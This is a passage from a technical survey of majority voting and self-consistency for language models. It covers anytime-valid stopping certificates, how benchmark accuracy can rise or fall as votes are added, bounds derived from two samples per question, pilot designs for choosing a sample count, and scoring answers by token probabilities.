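In 2025 Cordero-Encinar and Duncan built such a test for language models, the Martingale Majority Certificate. It runs two bets, one that the leading answer is more probable than the runner-up and one that it is more probable than all the remaining answers combined. It stops when both bets have reached 1/ε, where ε is the accepted error rate. If the budget runs out first, it returns the current leader without a certificate.

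Pooling the remaining answers lets the rule work even when the number of possible answers is unknown. A yes/no question has no remaining answers, so the result depends only on the bet against the runner-up. With more options, the pooled bet can be too hard to win. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the two answers outside the top pair have a combined probability of 0.4, equal to the leader's. The rule then has at most a 5% chance of ever issuing a certificate at ε = 5%, although a fixed vote of 61 samples finds the mode 95% of the time.

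For a yes/no question with probabilities p and 1 − p, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples needed as roughly

ln(1/ε) / [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

With ε = 5%, this gives about 8 samples for p = 0.9 and 150 for p = 0.6, not counting the extra samples needed because p is unknown. A user who knew the margin in the 0.6 case would need only 67. The certificate adapts to each question, but on hard ones it can require more than twice as many samples as a well-chosen fixed vote.

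On MATH-500, with a cap of 100 samples and ε = 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 74.9 samples and the 1.5-billion-parameter version used 86.5, with accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote. With a cap of 10, the averages were 9.7 and 9.9, which is almost no saving. Accepting a 40% error rate reduced the 7B model's average only from 74.9 to 73.1. Further training that concentrated each model's answers helped the smaller model more, reducing its average from 86.5 to 61.2.

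The published proof also assumes that, at every round, the current leader is no more probable than its rival, so it does not directly cover a run in which the true mode leads for a while and then loses the lead. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids this gap by keeping separate evidence for each answer, so no evidence is lost or assigned to the wrong answer when the leader changes.

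### CITE and answers that have not appeared yet

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, designed a test for a weaker and more useful condition, that one answer is more probable than each of the others taken separately. The user has to name that answer before the votes begin. An open-ended question adds a difficulty, because the true mode might not have appeared in the sample at all. CITE handles this in three parts and gives each a third of the error allowance:

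- It bets on the named answer against the strongest rival seen so far, and requires evidence of 3/ε.
- It calculates a lower limit, L, on the probability of the named answer.
- It calculates an upper limit, U, on the probability of any answer not yet seen. After t samples, U is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3.

Sampling stops when the evidence reaches 3/ε and L exceeds U. At ε = 5%, an answer that has not appeared in 12 samples could still have a probability as high as about 0.35. After 50 samples, that limit falls to about 0.12.

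Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples is at most of the order

(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/δ² + (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p))/p,

where p is the probability of the named answer and δ its margin. The fraction over δ² is the cost of separating it from the runner-up, and the fraction over p is the cost of ruling out unseen answers. The number of possible answers appears in neither.

On a yes/no question, the user already knows both possible answers, so protection against unseen answers is unnecessary. That protection raises the evidence threshold from 20 to 60, so with the evenly divided stake described earlier, stopping takes nine agreeing votes instead of seven.

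How CITE compares with the older Martingale Majority Certificate depends on how scattered the answers are. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93% of runs with a cap of 512 samples, using 234 on average, while the older rule certified it in at most 0.2% even with 2,048. On a set of science olympiad problems where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, CITE issued about twice as many certificates as the older rule. On ER-REASON, a test of emergency-room decisions where answers were concentrated, the two rules' certification rates never differed by more than 5.4 percentage points. CITE certified at least 98% of the ER-REASON cases for the open model Qwen3-30B, after an average of about 12 samples.

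### The Bayesian rule in Best-of-∞

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, avoided tests with a guaranteed error rate because they expected them to be too cautious and saw no good way to correct for an unknown and possibly unlimited number of answers. They designed their stopping rule to match an infinitely large vote with few samples. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor passes a chosen threshold. This ratio measures how strongly the votes favour the leading answer being the mode over its not being the mode.

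The rule uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that always reserves some probability for answers not yet seen. After n votes, the reserved share is α/(α + n). With the paper's setting of α = 0.3, that is 9% after three votes. The Bayes factor is approximately s × P/(1 − P), where P is the resulting probability that the leader is the mode and s is the number of distinct answers so far.

This rule is much more permissive than a betting test. By that formula, the Bayes factor is about 14 after a single vote, 37 after two agreeing votes and 89 after three, so any threshold of 10 or less accepts the first answer. The proof guarantees that the rule returns the mode only as the threshold and the sample cap both grow without limit. It gives no error rate for stopping at a particular threshold.

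Komiyama and colleagues tested the rule with gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 and found that an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed vote of 100. The amount of generated text fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because questions where sampling stops early also tend to have shorter answers.

### Refusing when the budget is too small

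A guaranteed test may still be undecided when the budget runs out. For this case, *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, which is to give no answer when the votes so far suggest that the budget is too small to settle the question. The other two options are to stop early, or to use the rest of the budget and return the winner.

They gave Qwen2.5-7B a budget of up to 16 samples per question and found that the version of their rule with a guarantee could never stop early. This was because they set cautious error limits, since the betting test can certify a unanimous yes/no vote after eight samples. For the experiments they used a version without a guarantee. On GSM8K it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight, but gave no answer to 18.8% of the questions. On MATH it gave no answer to about half of them and was right on 82.5% of the rest.

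### One prompt and a population of prompts

A certificate describes one answer distribution. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) show why a high rate of certificates does not prove that a model is consistent across a whole task.

They sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 30 times on each of 150 AIME problems. They took the most common answer among the first 10 samples as the leading answer, then scored each of the other 20 samples +1 if it agreed and −1 if it did not. A positive average on a problem means that more than half of those 20 samples agreed with the leading answer. The average across all problems was −0.15, so fewer than half of the later samples agreed overall. Yet a betting test run separately on each problem, with ε = 5%, certified the leading answer on 24% of them.

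Those certificates were not errors. All of them were for the 49 of the 150 problems with positive averages. Each supports the claim that the model favours a particular answer to one problem. The 5% limit applies to each such claim, not to how often certificates appear when the average over problems is negative.

More samples on the same problem do little to show that the model is consistent overall. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured a correlation of 0.48 between scores from the same AIME problem when pooled with other problems. By the formula for correlated votes, even unlimited samples on one problem are worth only about two independent ones for estimating the average across problems. They therefore bet once per problem, using that problem's average score. On the AIME data, this test never certified the model as consistent overall.

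For a fixed number of scored samples, the most precise estimate comes from one sample on each of as many problems as possible. If each problem also has a set-up cost, the best number of samples per problem is

√(set-up cost / cost per sample × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Treating the ten samples that name the leader as the set-up cost gives about three scored samples per AIME problem.

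On GSM8K, certificates for single problems and the claim about the whole set led to the same conclusion, because the model's sampled answers were unanimous on 283 of 300 problems and the average score was +0.96.

The same issue can arise within one prompt if the samples share text. Some systems save compute by generating the opening of a reasoning trace once and branching from it. A certificate then applies only to answers that follow that opening, and a different opening might lead to a different majority answer.

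### What early stopping does to a reported score

Stopping early leaves a maj@k score unchanged only if the rule waits until the leading answer can no longer lose. Under any other rule, different questions get different numbers of votes, and the result is neither maj@k for the maximum number of samples nor maj@k for the average number.

On a yes/no question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the Beta rule with a cap of 40 uses an average of 24 samples and is right 88% of the time. A fixed vote of 24 is right about 84% of the time, and a fixed vote of 40 about 90%. Labelling the result maj@40 would overstate the average number of votes used, while maj@24 would understate how many samples the user may need to draw, since 38% of runs use all 40.

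Whether stopping early raises or lowers accuracy also depends on the question. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over 40 samples is correct about 10% of the time and the Beta rule about 12%, because stopping early sometimes selects the less probable answer, which here is the correct one. On a benchmark with both kinds of question, the gains and losses partly cancel, which helps explain why published accuracies change so little.

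Reports of a score from an early-stopping system should therefore include the rule, its threshold, the cap on samples, the average number of samples and the share of questions that reached the cap. If the system can refuse to answer, they should also give the refusal rate alongside the accuracy. The 82.5% that Liu and colleagues report on MATH covers only the half of the questions that their rule answered, so it can't be compared with a maj@k score over all the questions.

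## Choosing one sample count for a whole benchmark

A benchmark normally uses the same sample count for every question, although more votes help on some questions and hurt on others. The choice therefore depends on the chance that a vote returns the correct answer, averaged over all the questions. The vote-accuracy curve gives this average for each sample count n.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

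Suppose a model answers half the questions on a yes/no benchmark correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time.

| Votes | 90% questions (%) | 40% questions (%) | Whole benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 35.2 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 31.7 | 65.4 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 26.7 | 63.3 |
| 39 | about 100 | about 10 | about 55 |
| Endless | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Three votes give the best score. To see why, consider what two extra votes can do. They change the winner only if the earlier 2m − 1 votes were split m to m − 1 and both new votes go to the trailing answer. If q is the chance that one sample is correct, the two extra votes change accuracy on that question by

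C(2m − 1, m) × [q(1 − q)]ᵐ × (2q − 1),

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m votes out of 2m − 1. The change is positive when q is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Going from one vote to three adds 7.2 points on the 90% questions and costs 4.8 on the 40% questions. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 and costs 3.5. The gain shrinks faster because q(1 − q) is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, and each further pair of votes multiplies by that number again.

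Chen and colleagues derived this step for a benchmark with two levels of difficulty. If a share α of the questions has accuracy p₁, above 1/2, and the rest have accuracy p₂, below 1/2, a curve that rises and then falls peaks near

n = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the example, this gives 2.8, and the nearest odd number is 3. However, the conditions in the published theorem are wrong, and they imply that the curve in this example always rises. The step formula in the proof is correct, and it implies that the curve must eventually fall if the easy questions are further from 50% than the hard ones, as with 90% and 40%.

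The benchmark score can also fall at first and then rise as votes are added. If the model's accuracy is 65% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, the score drops from 37.5% with one vote to 37.3% with three, then rises to 38.7% with five and towards 50% with more. Someone who tested only three votes would wrongly conclude that voting does not help.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to be checked against four possible verdicts, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the sample count went from 2 to 1,000. More votes helped on a claim where the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, but hurt on one where it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. These results contradict a common description of self-consistency, for example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that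 accuracy "improves monotonically with N".

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on individual questions falls. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA questions for two small models. In the same outputs, Gui and colleagues measured average gains of 0.32 and 0.65 points when the number of votes rose from 9 to 17.

### What two samples per question reveal

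Single-sample accuracy cannot show whether voting will help, because it does not separate errors that recur in every sample from errors that vary. For example, a model might score 74% on a yes/no test with one sample per question. If all its errors recur, a majority vote over three samples would still score 74%. If it instead has a 74% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is sampled, the vote would score 83.2% on average.

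In *Two Calls, Two Moments*, Liu shows that a second sample per question narrows the possibilities considerably. The method needs questions with known answers and only two possible answers each. Suppose both samples are right on 60% of the questions, exactly one is right on 28%, and both are wrong on 12%. The range for three votes follows in five steps:

1. Single-sample accuracy, the average of q, is μ = 0.60 + 0.28/2 = 0.74.
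2. Two samples are both right with probability q², so the average of q² is ν = 0.60.
3. A vote over three samples is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The benchmark's three-vote accuracy is therefore 3ν − 2c, where c is the average of q³. Two samples per question do not reveal c, but they limit it.
4. The expression q(q − a)² is never negative, so its average isn't either. Setting a = ν/μ gives c ≥ ν²/μ.
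5. The expression (1 − q)(q − b)² is never negative either. Setting b = (μ − ν)/(1 − μ) gives c ≤ ν − (μ − ν)²/(1 − μ).

Three-vote accuracy must therefore lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

In the example, these limits are 75.1% and 82.7%. The single-sample score of 74% alone would have given a range of 70.8% to 83.3%, which allows for a loss.

The lower limit also shows that three votes must beat one if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The limit exceeds μ when 2(μ − ν) > 1 − μ. The left side is the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer, and the right side is the share with both wrong plus half the share with exactly one correct. In the example, exactly one answer is correct in 28% of pairs and both are wrong in 12%, so three votes must beat one.

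Voting can still help on a benchmark that fails the test. In the benchmark of 90% and 40% questions, 33% of pairs have exactly one correct answer and 18.5% have both wrong. The benchmark therefore fails the test, but voting over three samples raises accuracy by 1.2 points.

Liu extends the method to any number of votes. For each sample count, the lower limit comes from a quadratic, a + bq + cq², that never exceeds the vote's accuracy for q between 0 and 1. The quadratic's average over the benchmark is a + bμ + cν, which the two samples determine, and the benchmark's accuracy cannot be lower than this average. A computer searches for the quadratic with the highest average. The upper limit comes from a quadratic that never falls below the vote's accuracy. Liu proves that no tighter limits are possible from μ and ν alone, because some mix of at most three difficulty levels reaches each limit.

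The limits say much less about very large votes. In the example, accuracy with endless votes could be anywhere from 52.4% to 100%. Two benchmarks that fit the same pairs show why:

| Mix of questions | One vote (%) | Three votes (%) | Endless votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.7% always right, 56.3% right 53.8% of the time | 74.0 | 75.1 | 100 |
| 52.4% right 95.8% of the time, 47.6% right just under half the time | 74.0 | 75.9 | 52.4 |

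With enough samples, a majority vote is almost certain to be right if each sample has a 53.8% chance of being correct, and almost certain to be wrong if that chance is just below 50%. Two samples per question are too few to tell these cases apart. The difference in vote accuracy also emerges slowly, since at 53.8% the vote needs about 455 samples to be right 95% of the time.

### Tests on QNLI and QQP

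Liu tried the method on two yes/no tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP). The votes were over direct answers from three small open models, without reasoning traces.

For two set-ups, Liu fixed the prompt and a high temperature of 2 in advance, then took two samples on each of 6,144 fresh examples.

| | QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | QNLI, Phi-4-mini |
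|---|---|---|
| Both right | 46.7% | 59.7% |
| Exactly one right | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| Both wrong | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Guaranteed gain from three votes, allowing for sampling error | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| Gain measured with a third sample on 1,024 examples | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |

Voting helped in both cases, as predicted. The guaranteed gains were well below the measured ones because they allow for both sampling error and the least favourable mix of questions.

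Even when voting improves on a set-up's single-sample score, a different set-up may score higher with one sample. In the QNLI test, Liu also varied the wording of the prompt at random, and three votes raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%. A single sample with one direct prompt scored 84.3% on the same examples.

Temperature also affects how much voting helps. On QQP, the gain from five votes with Llama was −0.06 points at temperature 0.2 and 2.57 points at temperature 2. But single-sample accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2% at the higher temperature, so five votes at temperature 2 scored about 62.7%, which is lower than one sample at temperature 0.2. Across 18 combinations of task, model and temperature, the gain from five votes ranged from −0.10 to 2.57 points.

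Two samples per example can also show that voting is not worth trying. On a yes/no test, three votes can change accuracy by at most half the share of examples on which two samples disagree. Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 gave two different answers on only 51 of 8,192 QNLI examples, or 0.6%. Allowing for sampling error and for the number of set-ups compared, Liu concludes that three votes could raise accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points and five votes by at most 0.47.

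The method is less informative on a small test with high accuracy. Of two samples from Qwen3-14B on each of 496 GSM8K problems, both were right on 441 problems, only one was right on 23 and neither was right on 32. Based on these pairs, a strict majority of nine votes would be correct on between 85.3% and 96.6% of problems. The measured share rose from 91.9% with one vote to 92.7% with nine, and plurality accuracy reached 93.3%. Only the lower limit applies to plurality accuracy, because it is never below the strict-majority share but can be above it.

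### What extra votes add for recent models

Gui and colleagues tested majority voting on 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, 3,203 of which have ten options. Going from 9 to 17 samples per question raised accuracy by 0.25 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and by 0.19, 0.29 and 0.56 points for gpt-oss-20b at high, medium and low reasoning effort. The 28,800 extra samples this took across the whole test added the equivalent of about 7 to 20 correct answers, depending on the model and reasoning effort. On 14 other sets of outputs, mostly from older models, the same increase changed accuracy by between −0.22 and 3.33 points, with a median of about 0.9.

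*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested voting on the five-option questions of the US law school admission test. The table shows some of its results for models from 2025 on 1,037 practice questions.

| Model | First sample (%) | Vote of five (%) | Gain (points) | All five agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 1.7 | 92.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 98.4 | 1.2 | 92.8 |
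| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 94.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5 | 94.9 | 0.4 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7 | 62.6 | 3.9 | 35.3 |

Across these questions and a newer 77-question test, the six larger models gave five identical answers on 89% to 97% of questions. Ku concludes that their errors are deterministic, meaning they recur in every sample. GPT-5's results do not fit that description well, because voting corrected 18 of its first sample's 28 wrong answers. But that sample may have been unlucky. In a separate run on the same questions, one GPT-5 sample scored 98.8%, which is 1.5 points higher, a difference almost as large as the apparent gain from voting. An average over all five samples would have been a better baseline.

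Small gains from voting also partly reflect how few errors there are to remove. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared majority votes over eight samples with single samples for eight open models, including two Qwen3 models tested with reasoning switched on and off. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points on average with reasoning and 3.5 without. The reasoning models made far fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without.

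*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports small gains for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points between one sample and 20. On MATH-500, its accuracy levelled off at about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample.

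These results are weak evidence about voting. Loo used only 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. Loo also had a second model read the sampled traces and choose the most consistent answer, instead of counting votes as self-consistency does. The slight fall on MATH-500 could come from that model's mistakes, from chance, or from a real decline like the one in the 90% and 40% example.

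Voting may not help very small models, even though they have more errors to correct. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared five votes with greedy decoding for models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting changed accuracy by −3 to +7 points. The worst result came from a set of 200 problems, where voting corrected eight wrong greedy answers but replaced 14 correct ones with wrong answers. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the comparison also includes any accuracy lost by switching from greedy decoding to sampling.

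Some late-2026 evaluations use repeated votes for grading. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times and gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Into the Unknown* chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge and took a majority vote over its four runs. For a pass/fail decision with fair tie-breaking, three runs would have been just as accurate. On one of the stricter pass decisions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in every run because it failed every submission, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accurate grading.

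*PPTBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding slides, used three pass/fail votes on each of 2,500 outputs. The votes split on 258 outputs, about 10%. One vote picked at random would have differed from the majority on a third of those, or 86 outputs, but many of these differences would have cancelled out, changing the overall pass rate by less than one point. The voting rule mattered more. At high effort, 404 of 500 outputs passed by majority, compared with 421 when one pass was enough and 366 when all three votes had to be passes.

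### More questions or more samples per question

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 traces could use 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. The better choice depends on where the variation in scores comes from. Liu splits the variance of a single right/wrong mark into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

Var(q) measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The average of q(1 − q) measures how much repeated samples vary on the same question, and it equals half the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer. In the example with 60%, 28% and 12%, the total is 0.1924, with 0.0524 from differences between questions and 0.14 from variation across repeated samples.

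With m randomly chosen questions and r samples on each, the standard error of the estimated single-sample accuracy is

√[Var(q)/m + (average of q(1 − q))/(mr)].

More questions reduce both parts, while more samples per question reduce only the second. The table shows the effect in the example.

| How 1,000 traces are used | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 sample each | 1.4 |
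| 500 questions, 2 samples each | 1.6 |
| 200 questions, 5 samples each | 2.0 |
| 100 questions, 10 samples each | 2.6 |

Taking one sample per question gives the most precise average, but we can't learn anything about voting from it. Taking two makes the average only 0.2 points less precise here and lets us use Liu's limits.

The number of questions is often fixed. GPQA's hardest set has 198, so an evaluator who wants more precision can only draw more samples. If the example's variances applied to this set, the standard error of the average score on those 198 questions would be 2.7 points with one sample per question and 0.9 with eight. If the evaluator used the same score to estimate performance on similar questions outside the test, the standard error would be at least 1.6 points, however many samples were drawn.

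Repeats are more valuable for measuring the gain from voting. On a yes/no question, voting over three samples can raise or lower accuracy by at most 9.6 points, so the true gain does not differ much between questions. But in Liu's QNLI check, which took three samples per question, the measured gain per question had a standard deviation of about 21 points. Most of that was sampling noise, which more repeats would reduce. At three samples per question, measuring the average gain to within half a point would take roughly 6,700 questions for the QNLI set-up and 9,500 for QQP.

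### A pilot for choosing the count

A small pilot can start with two samples per question and continue only if voting might make a worthwhile difference. If every output is valid, voting cannot change a benchmark's accuracy by more than the share of sample pairs that give different answers, regardless of the number of options or votes.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most probable answer to a question. The winner of a vote receives, on average, at least a share p₁ of the votes, so a randomly chosen sample from the vote differs from the winner with probability at most 1 − p₁. Two samples agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at most p₁, so they disagree with probability at least 1 − p₁. Voting therefore changes the answer no more often than two samples disagree, and the change in accuracy cannot exceed that disagreement rate.

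The pilot then has six steps:

1. Fix the prompt, temperature, extraction rule and tie rule. Decide how large a gain would justify the cost, such as one point for each doubling of the sample count.
2. Choose about 500 questions at random from those with known answers, and draw two samples on each. Calculate the share of pairs with different answers, with an upper confidence limit. If no pair disagrees, the 95% limit is 0.6%.
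3. If that limit is below the required gain, use one sample per question and stop.
4. Otherwise, draw more samples on the same questions, up to about twice the largest count under consideration. Save every extracted answer and every abstention. Calculate the vote-accuracy curve from these stored answers, by exact counting if possible.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in each gain by redrawing the questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating. Choose the smallest count for which no larger candidate is likely to add the required gain.
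6. Check the chosen count on questions that the pilot did not use. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, and a fresh test removes that advantage.

The number of options affects step 4. The next table uses the earlier benchmark, with 90% accuracy on half the questions and 40% on the other half, but varies the number of options. For four and ten options, it assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong answers.

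| Votes | Yes/no (%) | Four options (%) | Ten options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 65.4 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| 9 | 63.3 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

On yes/no tests, only odd counts are worth comparing, and if every output is valid, it is enough to record whether each answer was right. In this example, going from one vote to three gains 1.2 points over about 1.6 doublings, or about 0.75 points per doubling. Based on the pilot, three votes would be the choice if the required gain were half a point per doubling, but one vote if it were a full point. If, in the first two samples for each question, pairs with exactly one correct answer are clearly more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong, those samples are enough to show that three votes beat one. They don't show that more than three would be better still, because accuracy may fall at larger counts.

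On four-option tests, the evaluator needs to know which option each sample chose, not just whether it was right. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, accuracy is still rising at nine votes, but if they all fall on one wrong option, the yes/no column applies and three votes are best. Gui and colleagues found that for 17 of 18 sets of outputs, right/wrong marks were not enough to determine whether 17 votes beat 9 on average, even when combined with the number of invalid outputs and the number of options.

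**Ten-option tests.** Wrong votes can spread across more options, so the pilot should include larger counts, such as 17, before ruling them out. The evenly spread column shows the most that extra options could contribute, and the gain on real tests can be much smaller. On SuperGPQA, none of the four model settings gained as much as 0.6 points from 9 to 17 votes. An evaluator who required one point per doubling would stop at nine votes or fewer. One who needed every correct answer and could run the extra traces might still choose 17.

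## Scoring by the model's probabilities instead of by votes

A vote keeps only the answer that each sample ends in and ignores the token probabilities behind it. Researchers use those probabilities to choose answers in three different ways, which all go by names such as "probability scoring" or "confidence scoring":

- Direct scoring reads the probability of each option immediately after the question, with no reasoning trace.
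- Averaged scoring samples several traces, reads the probability of each option at the end of each one, and averages the readings.
- Weighted voting counts votes as usual but gives more weight to traces with a higher probability or confidence score.

### One question scored four ways

In an invented example, a question has options A to D, and B is correct. When prompted for a letter straight away, the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.25, C 0.35 and D 0.10. The model then writes five traces. For each trace, the table gives the probability of each letter at the end, the letter sampled there, and a confidence score.

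| Trace | A | B | C | D | Sampled letter | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | B | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | B | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | A | 0.4 |

The four methods return three different answers:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
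| Direct scoring | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | C |
| Plain vote | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Averaged scoring | 0.344 | 0.540 | 0.092 | 0.024 | B |
| Weighted vote | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | B |

Averaged scoring returns B because the model was almost certain of B at the end of the two traces that chose it, but much less certain of A at the end of the three that chose A. If the model had given A a probability of 0.95 in traces 1 and 2, averaged scoring would have returned A, as the plain vote does. The advantage of averaged scoring over a plain vote therefore depends on how uncertain the model usually is at the end of a trace.

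### Direct scoring

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of direct scoring. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator takes the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. This takes one pass through the model with no sampling, so the score has no sampling noise.

When a model answers without reasoning, the letter with the highest probability is the mode of the answer distribution, so direct scoring picks the same answer as a vote over unlimited sampled direct answers. An evaluator who can read the probabilities therefore has no reason to vote over one-word answers to a fixed prompt.

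Letter scoring is sensitive to the order of the options, because models tend to favour some positions over others. Averaging over every order removes this preference, and takes two passes for a yes/no question and 24 for four options.

The alternative is to score the full text of each option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This suits prompts that don't list the options, but it penalises long answers, since every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, known as length normalisation, can overcorrect. Suppose "Peru" is one token with a probability of 0.06, and the three tokens of "Papua New Guinea" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.98 and 0.99. Peru wins on full probability, by 0.06 to 0.049. After length normalisation, Papua New Guinea wins by 0.36 to 0.06, because its last two words are almost certain after the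 first. Letter scoring avoids the problem because every option is one token long.

The letter with the highest probability can also differ from the answer the model then writes. In one of Molfese and colleagues' examples, a model asked to describe a desert environment settled on C, "arid and parched", after a few sentences, but the letter with the highest probability was A. The researchers had people read 1,000 outputs from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and record the answer each output gave. They then measured how well automatic methods matched the recorded answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when the match is perfect.

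| Method | No format required | Fixed answer format | Worked examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching on the text | 90.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 |

Without a required format, the model often starts its reply with something other than a letter, so the letter probabilities at that position have little to do with its eventual answer. Most of this mismatch doesn't show up in average accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, letter scoring without a required format gave an accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 59.7% for the answers that a specialised extraction model found in the text.

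### Averaging option probabilities over traces

Let r be the text of a trace up to the point where the answer letter comes next, and let P(a | x, r) be the probability of letter a at that point. Averaged scoring estimates the probability of answer a as

(1/n) × Σ P(a | x, rᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

A plain vote draws one letter from the same probabilities and records a one or a zero for answer a. The average result of that draw is P(a | x, r), so both methods are unbiased estimates of P(a | x). *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the estimation error of a vote share consists entirely of variance, which falls in proportion to 1/n. Averaged scoring removes part of that variance. By the law of total variance,

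variance of one vote = variance of P(a | x, r) between traces + average of P(a | x, r) × (1 − P(a | x, r)).

The variance of a vote comes partly from differences between traces in the probability they give an answer, and partly from drawing a letter at random. Recording the probability itself removes the second part, which is never negative. With the same number of independent traces, averaging the probabilities therefore estimates any answer's probability with a variance no higher than that of counting votes. Statisticians call this kind of improvement Rao–Blackwellisation.

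The guarantee requires both methods to use the same temperature. If the model samples at 0.7 but the software reports probabilities at 1, the evaluator has to convert them. In a two-way choice, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1 become 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.7. The evaluator should also leave the letter probabilities as they are when some probability goes to other tokens, because rescaling them to add up to one would give a full vote to a trace that was unlikely to produce a valid answer.

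Averaged scoring can estimate each answer's probability better than a vote and still be less likely to return the mode. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.45 after 60% of traces and 0.95 after the other 40%, which makes 0.65 overall. With one trace, a vote returns "yes" 65% of the time, but averaged scoring returns it only 40% of the time, because it picks "no" whenever the probability of "yes" is 0.45. With five traces, averaged scoring returns "yes" 92% of the time and a vote does so 76% of the time.

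How many traces the method saves depends on how strongly each trace determines the answer. The next table uses the earlier yes/no question with overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where a vote needs 67 samples to return the mode 95% of the time.

| Probability of "yes" at the end of a trace | Variance removed | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 67% | about 22 |
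| 0.95 or 0.05 | 20% | about 54 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.4% | 67 |

If the trace only restates the question, one reading of the answer probabilities is enough. But if the trace ends with "so the result must be B" just before the answer, the model is almost certain to answer B, and reading that letter's probability gives the same information as recording the vote.

### What remains uncertain at the answer token

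*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured the answer-token margin for Qwen2.5-7B on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA's hardest set, with 64 samples per question. This margin is the log-probability of the letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. It is expressed in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of m nats means odds of eᵐ to one for the written letter over the other. It differs from the margin of the answer distribution, which compares answers across all traces.

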